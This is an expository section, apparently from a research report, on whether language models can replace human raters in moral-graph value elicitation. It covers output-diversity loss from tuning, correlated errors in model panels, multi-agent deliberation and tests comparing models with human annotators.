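Training on comparisons can favor the majority's preference even when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Comparisons record only which answer each rater prefers, so one student's mild impatience counts as much as another's need for the money. As a result, the trained chatbot mentions the grants less often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove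 that no method can always determine each answer's average benefit from comparisons alone.

Pooling raters' judgments does little harm when they disagree at random. If their errors are equally large for every answer, the reward ranks answers by their average benefit. But the few people who hold a minority insight disagree with everyone else consistently and for a reason, so their disagreement is not random.

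### Models before and after tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows how much of the narrowing comes from tuning. Sorensen and colleagues did this for three model families, using 1,000 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and 658 from Habermas, a set of opinion questions with seven possible answers. The table gives the distance between a model's probabilities and people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

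| Model family | Questions | Base model | Standard tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | GlobalOpinionQA | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalOpinionQA | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Habermas | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3 14B | Habermas | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Habermas | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

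Standard tuning roughly tripled the distance for Gemma and Qwen and raised it by about half for Llama. The researchers think this is mostly because the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer.

The same test also had models predict a person's next answer on the World Values Survey from some of their other answers, which is close to building a digital twin. Tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average penalty, the same logarithmic one used in text prediction, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the tuned model was much more confident when it was wrong.

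The same spread of answers can come from two different populations. If a model says "yes" 60% of the time, it might represent 60 people who are sure of "yes" and 40 who are sure of "no", or 100 people who can't decide. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, distinguished these cases by asking each simulated person twice. One task was to name the colour that goes best with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". A real person's two answers were closer to each other than to other people's answers, as one would expect if individuals really differ.

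Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of small models, with one model in each pair given preference training and the other not. Some of the preferences came from AI raters. The preference-trained models were generally less diverse, but none of the models reached human diversity, so preference training can't account for the whole gap.

Tuning changes which ideas a model offers and how often it repeats them. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for the best answer to the climate crisis, wording the question in 64 ways and sampling 50 replies to each wording. The odds that a reply mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large tuned models than in small base models. Tuning made replies less likely to mention social and political approaches, alternative economic systems or nuclear energy.

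The 45-fold figure combines the effects of tuning and size, but small tuned models moved in the same direction. On poverty and homelessness, large tuned models mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often than the base models did, and landlord and pension reform less often. Basic income is a fairly radical idea, so the models were not simply avoiding radical proposals. If something similar happens when a model writes values cards, a few familiar values would crowd out the rest before voting starts.

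### Losing the ability to argue the other side

Personas could get around a narrow default if the model could still take up other views on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also weakens this ability. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time and left all the questions on work and family out of training.

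After training on example answers from one side, the models soon chose that side on nearly all the unseen questions. They also got worse at answering from the opposite side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. In the multiple-choice test, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt named. Longer training and a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model both made this worse. Preference training had the same effects.

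When models failed to answer from the other side, they usually also failed to recognise which answer belonged to it. Dierking and colleagues then took Llama models that had lost nearly all of this ability and trained them only to match answers to sides. Recognition and the ability to answer from either side both rose above 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition prompts resembled the test prompts, which may explain part of the recovery.

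Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answer. A persona that writes a convincing defence of a minority's view may therefore still vote with the majority. The experiment used deliberately one-sided data, whereas developers train real chat models for many aims at once, so those models may lose less of this ability.

### When the spread survives

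Tuning doesn't always remove diversity, and the method alone doesn't determine how much remains. The best evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) followed three lines of 7B models from the same base. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks including summaries, maths and contested topics. The table shows each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

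| Line | Training on example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity while learning from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, before preference training began. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think model, then learned from a wider range of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity before preference training reduced it again. This suggests the variety of the examples matters as much as the type of training, though the recovery could also come from retraining a narrowed model.

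The RL-Zero models skipped both earlier stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, rewarding it for tasks such as maths, code and following instructions. Their 93% result shows that reinforcement learning need not destroy diversity, but most of those rewards had little to do with opinions. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but their stories were judged no better. The other two lines wrote better stories that were much more alike. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a model's first word fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and its answers became more similar.

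In the Think line, the final model lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. It still used a wide vocabulary, so its answers could seem more varied at a glance than they were. Making the Think models answer without their usual written reasoning didn't restore the diversity.

Sorensen and colleagues' method, Spectrum Tuning, shows that tuning can preserve a spread of answers if it rewards one. They trained models on more than 40 sources, many of them records of people giving different answers to the same question, using the same penalty as in text prediction. On new datasets, the tuned models matched people's answers better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in another 10, and worse in one. They also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers. Starting from models with standard tuning gave the same average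 distance from people's answers as starting from base models, so the spread lost in standard tuning could be recovered. However, Spectrum-tuned models were generally worse than standard tuned ones at ordinary tasks with one right answer.

Slocum and colleagues changed the penalty in preference training so that separate settings control diversity and closeness to the starting model. In theory, the right setting gives each view a share in line with the raters' preferences, adjusted for the starting model's lean. In their experiments, quality began to fall before they reached that setting, and a middle one worked best.

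Ku and colleagues tested the effect of safety training by removing the part of three models' internal activity that makes them refuse requests, then repeating their Taiwanese survey. Retained spread rose from 85% to 90% in gpt-oss 120B, but it fell from 84% to 76% in Qwen3.5 and from 67% to 45% in Gemma 3. Safety training evidently affects models differently. But removing refusals leaves the rest of a model's tuning in place, so the experiment can't show what preference training as a whole did, and its results don't necessarily conflict with the findings above.

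### Sampling settings

Even a model that has kept a spread of views can give just one of them. The simplest way to get an answer is to take the most likely one every time, so an answer with a probability of 51% is given 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that the entropy of models' answer probabilities on the World Values Survey was between 0.17 and 0.51, compared with 0.766 for people. Always taking the most likely answer reduces the models' entropy to zero.

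Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities keeps whatever spread the model has. A setting called temperature, *t*, then makes the draw more or less even:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 84% and 16%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 60% and 40%. The Singaporean personas could be unanimous about benefits fraud at a temperature of 1 because the model gave almost no probability to any other answer.

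Higher temperatures could in principle undo the sharpening. In the example with a beta of 0.1, a temperature of 11 would bring the 98.9% back to 60% if the model chose only between the two answers. With longer text, raising the temperature soon makes the output incoherent. At a temperature of 1.4, a model that Slocum and colleagues had given standard preference training wrote stories containing non-words and scraps of code. Murthy and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found that temperatures low enough to keep the text coherent did little to restore differences within demographic groups. Sorensen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10, and even at the best setting their own models gave more distinct valid answers than standard tuned models.

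Temperature also can't change which of two one-word answers is more likely. If a model gives "no" a 90% probability on a story that most people would accept, a higher temperature moves that figure towards 50% but never below it. With hundreds of simulated votes, the majority would still usually be wrong. With 15 votes, about as many as each arrow could have had in the American trial, nearly even probabilities would leave the result mostly to chance.

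## From individual ratings to winning values

A moral graph combines ratings twice, first in the vote on each story and then in the PageRank ranking. Model raters that disagree too little can change which value wins, but they don't always.

### When lost disagreement does no harm

A majority rule looks only at which side has more votes, so personas that exaggerate a real majority still produce the same arrow.

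A model that reliably takes the majority's side could do better than a small group of people. Each arrow in the American trial had at most about 15 votes. Suppose 60% of the public would say yes to a story and nobody is unsure. Fifteen people picked at random would have a no majority about 21% of the time. That chance is 35% if the public splits 55–45, and 5% if it splits 70–30. On 60–40 stories, a model therefore does better than 15 people if it picks the majority's side more than 79% of the time, even if its answers hardly vary.

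Models do seem to pick the majority's side when the choice is easy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 14 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the whole set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and favored the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When only the number of dependents differed, some models went the other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependents, and asking it 60 times did not remove the mismatch.

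### Close calls and open conflicts

In the same study, 17.3% of people's choices went against what most people chose. A model's repeated answers went against its own usual choice only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues also let the models express indecision, for example by flipping a coin, but the models rarely used that option.

Voters can answer "not sure", which can keep an arrow out of a moral graph. Suppose 7 of 15 people say yes to a story, 4 say no and 4 are not sure. Seven is not a majority of 15, so no arrow is added. If a model split the four unsure votes evenly between yes and no, the count would be 9 to 6 and the arrow would be added.

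A missing arrow is sometimes the right result, because, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out, when they omit an unresolved conflict the graph contains no recommendation between the two values and a model trained on it has some discretion. Suppose people split 50–50 on the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth", but 95 of 100 personas accept it. The model-rated graph would then steer a chatbot towards personal conscience in every conversation of that kind. The graph would show an ordinary arrow, with no sign that people disagreed.

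Klingefjord and colleagues also expect some questions to be struggles over power that no wiser value can settle. They think these would show up as cycles, in which people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. Their method can't resolve a cycle, so they suggest training separate models for different people or deciding another way, such as by voting. A cycle is still a useful warning of such a struggle, but raters who all share one consistent view would never produce one.

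### Who votes on which story

In the trial, the software compared the text of each participant's values card with the available stories and showed the participant the three closest matches. Someone who had written about sitting with the bereaved was therefore more likely than others to judge a story about grief, so the people who voted on an arrow were not a random sample of the participants.

This can change the outcome. Suppose 5 of 100 people are widowed, and all 5 think the person who learned to sit with grieving friends became wiser. Of the other 95, 40 agree. That makes 45 of 100, so a vote of the whole group would produce no arrow. But if the software shows the story to the 5 widowed people and 10 of the others, about 9 of the 15 will probably say yes, and the arrow goes in.

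The matching gives extra weight to people who have thought about the subject, without anyone naming them as experts. But it could cause a view that only insiders share to win, and it relies on the similarity of two texts, which is a rough guide to experience. Participants who had considered an abortion held many different values, so the software may have matched them with quite different stories.

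A model that judges every story gives no one's experience extra weight. Researchers could match personas to stories in the same way, but this helps only if widowed personas judge stories about grief as widowed people do. They might instead vote like all the other personas, or all give one stereotyped answer, as the simulated philosophers did when models tied their beliefs too closely to their specialisms.

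### A graph with three values

A small graph shows how much one arrow can matter. In the grieving friend example, 70 of 100 people would cheer the friend up (P), and the 5 who are widowed would keep the friend company (M). Suppose the other 25 would leave the friend alone for a while (Q). After reading the stories, most people judge that moving from Q to P is a gain in wisdom, and that moving from P to M is too.

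One way to understand PageRank is to imagine somebody wandering around the graph. At each step they follow an arrow with a probability of 85%, the usual setting, and otherwise jump to a value at random. If no arrow leads away from a value, they always jump. A value's score is the share of time they spend there. If each value receives an equal share *b* from the jumps, the scores are

Q = b

P = b + 0.85Q = 1.85b

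M = b + 0.85P = 2.57b

The scores must add up to 1, so *b* is 0.184. M wins with 0.474, although only 5 people proposed it. It gains directly from the arrow from P to M and indirectly from the arrow from Q to P, because everyone who judged P wiser than Q also raised the score of whatever P leads to.

Now suppose a model does the voting and gets the step between P and M wrong.

| How the values are ranked | M (keep company) | P (cheer up) | Q (leave alone) |
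|---|---|---|---|
| People's arrows, Q to P and P to M | 0.474 | 0.341 | 0.184 |
| Model omits the arrow from P to M | 0.260 | 0.481 | 0.260 |
| Model reverses it, so it runs from M to P | 0.213 | 0.574 | 0.213 |
| Model draws arrows both ways between P and M | 0.464 | 0.486 | 0.050 |
| Direct vote, as a share of 100 people | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The popular value wins in every row except the first. Reversing the arrow lowers the widowed people's value the most, leaving it tied with leaving the friend alone. But a model can also change the winner without preferring P. If it tends to answer "no", the arrow from P to M disappears. If it accepts any well-told story, it approves the move in both directions, which creates a cycle and puts P slightly ahead. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in the one cycle they found. Doing the same here would remove both arrows between P and M and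 give the same scores as omitting the arrow from P to M.

Real graphs are larger but not much denser. The American graph had 100 arrows for 85 values, an average of just over one arrow leading to each value, so many values must depend on a single vote by about 15 people. The rise of "Informed Autonomy" also depended on arrows like the one from P to M.

### Tidy rankings from inconsistent answers

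PageRank returns a ranking for any set of arrows, even an inconsistent one. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their graph, which they take as a sign that participants' judgments are consistent. A model-rated graph with few cycles would be weaker evidence of consistency, because combining a model's answers can create an order that its separate answers lack.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* reports an experiment in which five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking when the model had to pick the violation ranked worse at least half the time, and only 8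 did when it had to do so 90% of the time. Swapping the order changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical care as the most serious principle to violate in one order and the second least serious in the other.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models now had a clear ranking with physical care first and loyalty last, which is also how most people rank those two. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's own 12 sets. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason first might answer more consistently.

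Averaging over both orders cancels a simple preference for whichever option comes first, but it also hides the arrows that depend on the order.

### How many raters 500 ratings are worth

It is easy to collect 500 ratings from a model, and 480 votes out of 500 look decisive. How much they are worth depends on how often the raters make the same mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between two raters' errors across many questions, so that 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. If *n* ratings each have variance *s²*, the variance of their average is

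s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent ratings has variance *s²/m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent raters, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of ratings | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

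The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many ratings researchers collect. With a correlation of 0.5, 500 ratings carry about as much information as 2 independent ones, and another 4,500 add almost nothing. Ratings from 15 people with a correlation of 0.1 would carry about three times as much information as those 5,000.

Nobody has measured *r* for wisdom comparisons. If one model gives the same answer every time, *r* and the effective number are both close to 1. Personas could lower the correlation, but only if their errors differ. The formula also describes only how precise an average is, so it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

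### Panels of different models

Researchers could ask several different models instead of one model many times. This should help if the models' errors differ, but the evidence so far suggests they mostly don't.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli had answers from 100 people for each of 1,000 sentence pairs and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with most of them. The task has nothing to do with morality, but the majority of human votes decides the right answer, as it does for an arrow.

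The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent raters, and even a very large panel of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6. If the nine models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs.

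Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Using only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Asking the models to reason before answering also made things worse, because it led them to make the same mistakes more often.

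People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to the same questions are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. The equivalent number of independent answers was about twice as high for people as for the models.

More accurate models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or basic design. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and found the same link with accuracy, but little difference between developers. Ten raters made from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent raters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were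 right over 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters.

The errors of strong and weak models overlapped much less, with a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six strong models with five weak ones raised the effective number of independent raters to 3.8. But adding independent raters helps less if they are often wrong. The mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate of those tested on one dataset, at 71.3%, but on the other it scored 91.5%, while the three strong models alone scored 93.3%.

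Hossain and colleagues also show how shared errors can mislead researchers. They drew samples of 100 questions from one category and counted the votes of ten raters made from small open models. A significance test found a winner in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each question as one observation. A researcher who reports 480 out of 500 votes for an arrow would make the same mistake of treating the votes as independent.

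A majority of models can also outvote the one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered exam-style questions about Colombian law. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

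Researchers can tell when a lone model is right about a law question because there is an answer key, but wisdom comparisons have none. If eight models rate moving from P to M as no gain and one rates it as a gain, that one rating may reflect what the widowed people know, or it may be wrong. A majority vote discards the disagreement before anyone can look into it.

### Models in discussion

People in a moral graph trial vote after reading someone's reasons. Researchers could similarly have several models discuss a question before they vote. Discussion changes models' answers, but apparently not in the same ways it changes people's.

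In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas over six rounds. They tested six models and compared each one's group judgments with its judgments alone. The groups rated directly harming one person to help more people, such as pushing someone to save five others, as more acceptable. Ratings of indirect harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

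Human groups shift in the same direction, mainly because they pay more attention to consequences. The model groups seemed to give less weight to moral rules or to become more impartial between strangers and friends. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the shift after discussion can't have come from combining different points of view.

The format of the discussion also matters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, chose 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on the Reddit forum. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs for up to four rounds. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. In its 1,000 debates with Gemini, it changed its verdict in 6, while Gemini changed its own in 412. In 290 debates the two disagreed at first and later agreed,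 and at least 284 of these must have ended on GPT-4.1's opening verdict.

When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to go along with the others, and the speaking order strongly affected its verdicts. A graph based on such debates would partly reflect which model is least likely to change its verdict, or which one speaks first. GPT-4.1 also cleared the person who posted the dilemma in about 80% of its opening verdicts, compared with a little over half for the other two models, so its tendency to keep those verdicts would bias the result toward clearing the poster.

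*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares 1,980 discussions among groups of five models with real citizens' assemblies on the same 12 topics. Before and after each discussion, participants rated statements about the topic and ranked possible policies. The models' arguments were as respectful and well justified as people's, but the models' starting views varied only about a third as much. The models' views also moved further apart during discussion, whereas views in human assemblies usually move closer together. Giving the models personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

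Flechtner also measured whether participants' policy choices were consistent with the considerations they said mattered. Groups can improve on this measure while still disagreeing, so it suits questions with no single right answer. The models improved only a little, mostly on practical topics and not on ethically contested ones, which are the kind a moral graph has to handle.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked whether models change their minds because of what others say. Groups of six Korean personas debated policy questions for three rounds, and 35% to 50% of the personas changed sides, depending on the question. The researchers then repeated the experiment with each persona seeing only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models tested, the groups reached almost the same positions on average as before, so much of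 the apparent persuasion did not depend on the other participants.

This is a serious problem for simulated wisdom votes, which are supposed to show how people respond to someone else's reasons. Jang and colleagues tested this more directly by showing each persona the same argument against its current view and changing only its stated source. In every model, fewer personas switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. When the prompt presented the argument as the persona's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% switched. Researchers who ask models to judge stories should check whether the vote depends on who tells the story.

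Jang and colleagues also compared the simulation with a real case, a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% supported resuming at first, 59.3% after they had studied the materials, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. The simulation's 498 personas were based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents, and they went through similar stages.

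The personas' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate, a majority favored halting construction in all six models, the opposite of what the real panel decided. Some difference was likely because the real session was much longer and included experts and moderators. But all six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly, so having that information did not lead their personas to the same decision.

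Discussion among models is more promising as a source of arguments. The Korean personas nearly doubled the number of different reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and Jang and colleagues suggest using simulations to show people a range of arguments. In a moral graph, models could propose values or stories this way while people cast the votes. The benefit of adding models shrinks quickly, though. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of models write research proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas they produced. Going from three models to seven raised the estimate only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups in which every model talked to every other also settled on similar ideas sooner.

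### No direct comparison yet

Searches turned up no published comparison between a moral graph rated by models and one rated by people, so we don't know how many arrows would differ or whether the same values would win. The studies above suggest where a model-rated graph is likely to go wrong, but they used kidney patients, Reddit posts, policy questions and tasks with an answer key rather than moral graphs.

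The closest test seems to be in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026). The researchers used ten models' choices to score people's past actions on a single moral scale, with the Elo system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They then showed 25 people ten pairs of profiles and asked which person in each pair was morally better. Five of the pairs compared someone with one very good act and one mildly bad act to someone with two mildly good acts. On those five, where people had to weigh a good quality against a bad one, they agreed with the models' ranking about half the time, so the ranking was little help in predicting their choices. With only 25 people, the estimate is rough.

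## Testing model raters against people

Without a direct comparison of moral graphs, the evidence for a model rater usually comes from a simpler test. Researchers collect human answers to a set of questions, treat the most common answer to each as correct, and count how often the model gives it.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that high agreement between model and human ratings doesn't show that either set measures the right thing. Their example is a well-known collection of summaries that people rated for fluency. Three later studies compared models' ratings with the human ones, but one gave its models no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and the third mixed the original definition with a term for a speech disorder. Wisdom is harder to define than fluency, so people and a model could give matching ratings while judging different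 things.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that the score also has no clear ceiling. Individual people disagree with the majority too, so none of them would score 100%. Researchers can't tell whether a model's 70% is good or poor unless they know how well a typical person would do.

### Always siding with the majority

Always giving the majority's answer raises a rater's match rate, as Li and colleagues proved. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on every story, and the minority isn't always the same people. A rater that always gives the majority's answer then matches a randomly chosen voter 75% of the time, while an average person does so 62.5% of the time.

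In this example, nobody can score higher than the majority rater, and a person can tie with it only by siding with the majority on every story. About 42% of people would do that over three stories, the number each participant judged in the American trial. Over ten stories only 6% would, so the majority rater would outscore the other 94% even though it only repeats the majority view. Over twenty stories, 0.3% of people would tie with it.

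A rater who always votes with the 25 voters in the minority, perhaps because they have lived through what the stories describe, matches a randomly chosen voter only 25% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Someone who votes the same way by mistake gets the same score.

### Could a model take one voter's place?

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror introduced in 2025, deals with the missing ceiling by comparing the model with individual annotators. An annotator is anyone who labels items for researchers, such as a voter on a story. In each round, the researchers leave out one annotator and measure how well that person and the model each agree with the others. The model wins the round if it does at least as well as the person, after an allowance of 0.10 for crowd workers and up to 0.20 for experts. It passes the test if it wins at least half of the rounds,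 as the majority rater in the example easily would.

This test requires the same people to label every item, which didn't happen in the moral graph trial. Omar and colleagues removed the requirement in a successor, AltRA-Test. A program repeatedly draws a sample of items and picks three human answers to each. It then swaps one of the three for the model's answer and compares how well the two panels agree internally. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

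alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, swapping it in raises the panel's disagreement by no more than 10%.

The table applies this to the 75–25 example, assuming the majority accepts half of the stories and rejects the other half. The pass mark is then an alpha of about 0.18, before allowing for sampling error.

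| Third member of the panel | Matches a random voter | Panel's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Model that always votes with the majority | 75% | 0.42 |
| Model that votes at random | 50% | 0.08 |
| Model that always votes with the minority | 25% | −0.25 |

A panel that includes the majority rater looks much more reliable than a panel of three people. Something similar happens with real data. In one collection of everyday moral conflicts, people's judgments had an alpha of 0.38, and replacing one person in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed AltRA-Test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of those 71 they raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues conclude from this that the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. That is reasonable when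 the items have correct answers. On photographs with known labels, 8 of the 9 model set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. On a question of wisdom, agreement could rise because the panel no longer reflects how much people disagree.

Omar and colleagues simulated this problem with ten annotators in two groups, each with its own view of the right answer. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when it made more errors than people. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered, even when the model made fewer errors than people. The gap in pass rates closed as the groups approached equal size.

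A useless model can also pass if people barely agree, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. A simulated model that answered at random never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Under the table's assumptions, an alpha of 0.2 requires an average split of about 72–28. Stories that divide people 60–40 would have an alpha of 0.04, so the test would be worthless for the closest votes, where a model is most likely to pick the wrong side.

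The test has two variants for cases where disagreement matters. In one, researchers run it separately within each group of raters. The paper does this with ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies were, from 123 people sorted into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

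The other variant also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much. This variant suits wisdom ratings better but needs many more items. In simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300, whereas about 100 items are often enough for the ordinary test.

The results also depend heavily on the task. All 11 models that read text passed when they guessed star ratings from restaurant reviews. None passed when they rated how persuasive an argument was, and adding any of them to the panel cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 or less. Judging whether a story shows a gain in wisdom is probably more like rating arguments than guessing stars.

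### Predicting what a group thinks

Model raters do best when the task is to estimate a group's average opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to estimate what share of American women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The researchers calculated the true share for each of 120 comments from the verdicts of other members of the group, about 55 per comment for women and men and 15 for non-binary people. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the true share than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

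Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting the average squared error of *k* combined estimates into three parts:

error = bias² + (correlation × variance) + (1 − correlation) × variance / k

Bias is how far the estimates miss on average. The other two parts come from rearranging the earlier formula for averaging ratings with correlated errors. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last part.

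People's estimates vary widely, while a model gives nearly the same figure each time, so the model has a large advantage when *k* is small. People were also more biased, usually guessing too low. Amin and colleagues suggest that this is because people know an unrepresentative slice of any group and assume its members react as they do. Two separate errors of 10 points would add 100 each to the squared error, but if they push the same way, they make a 20-point error that adds 400. A model's errors come partly from gaps in its training text and partly from later tuning, so they are less likely to push the same way. The data fit this account, since people did worse at predicting groups they didn't belong to, especially when women predicted men. But the study couldn't measure the two sources of bias separately.

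A model as accurate as three to five voters is useful, but that is a small sample. If 60 of 100 people would accept a story, one voter's answer typically misses the true share by 49 points, the average of four voters by 24, and the average of 15 by 13. Fifteen is about the most voters that any arrow had in the American trial. If the toxicity result carried over, 15 voters would still estimate opinion better than one model, and asking the same model again would barely help because its bias would remain. The model would be most useful for the many pairs of values that no person judges.

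The advantage also shrinks for small groups. On the chatbot safety ratings, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, made larger errors for less common racial groups. Errors rose in all 16 models tested as the target group narrowed from college graduates to female graduates and then to Black and Latina female graduates. They did not follow this pattern in another series that narrowed to less-educated young men, so narrower groups aren't always harder to predict.

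Amin and colleagues then tested whether people and models could predict which comments two groups would rate differently. For men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.31 for human raters from the relevant group, but 0.08 or less for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to high. A model can therefore estimate each group's average fairly well from a general sense of which comments are offensive, even if it can't predict which comments a minority sees differently.

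Reasoning could make forecasts worse. One comment included the words "men are trash", and 89% of non-binary raters found it toxic. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the comment's target and predicted 42%. In the reasoning Amin and colleagues read, models tended to stop estimating what people would say and apply their own definition of toxicity. A model asked to forecast votes on the grieving friend's story could similarly start judging the story itself.

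### An average is not a verdict on wisdom

The toxicity study defined the right answer as the share of the group that said yes. A model could predict that share perfectly without assessing whether the comment was harmful. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

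Defenders of model raters reasonably reply that arrows record majority votes, so a model that predicts the votes correctly would be no more wrong about wisdom than the voters are.

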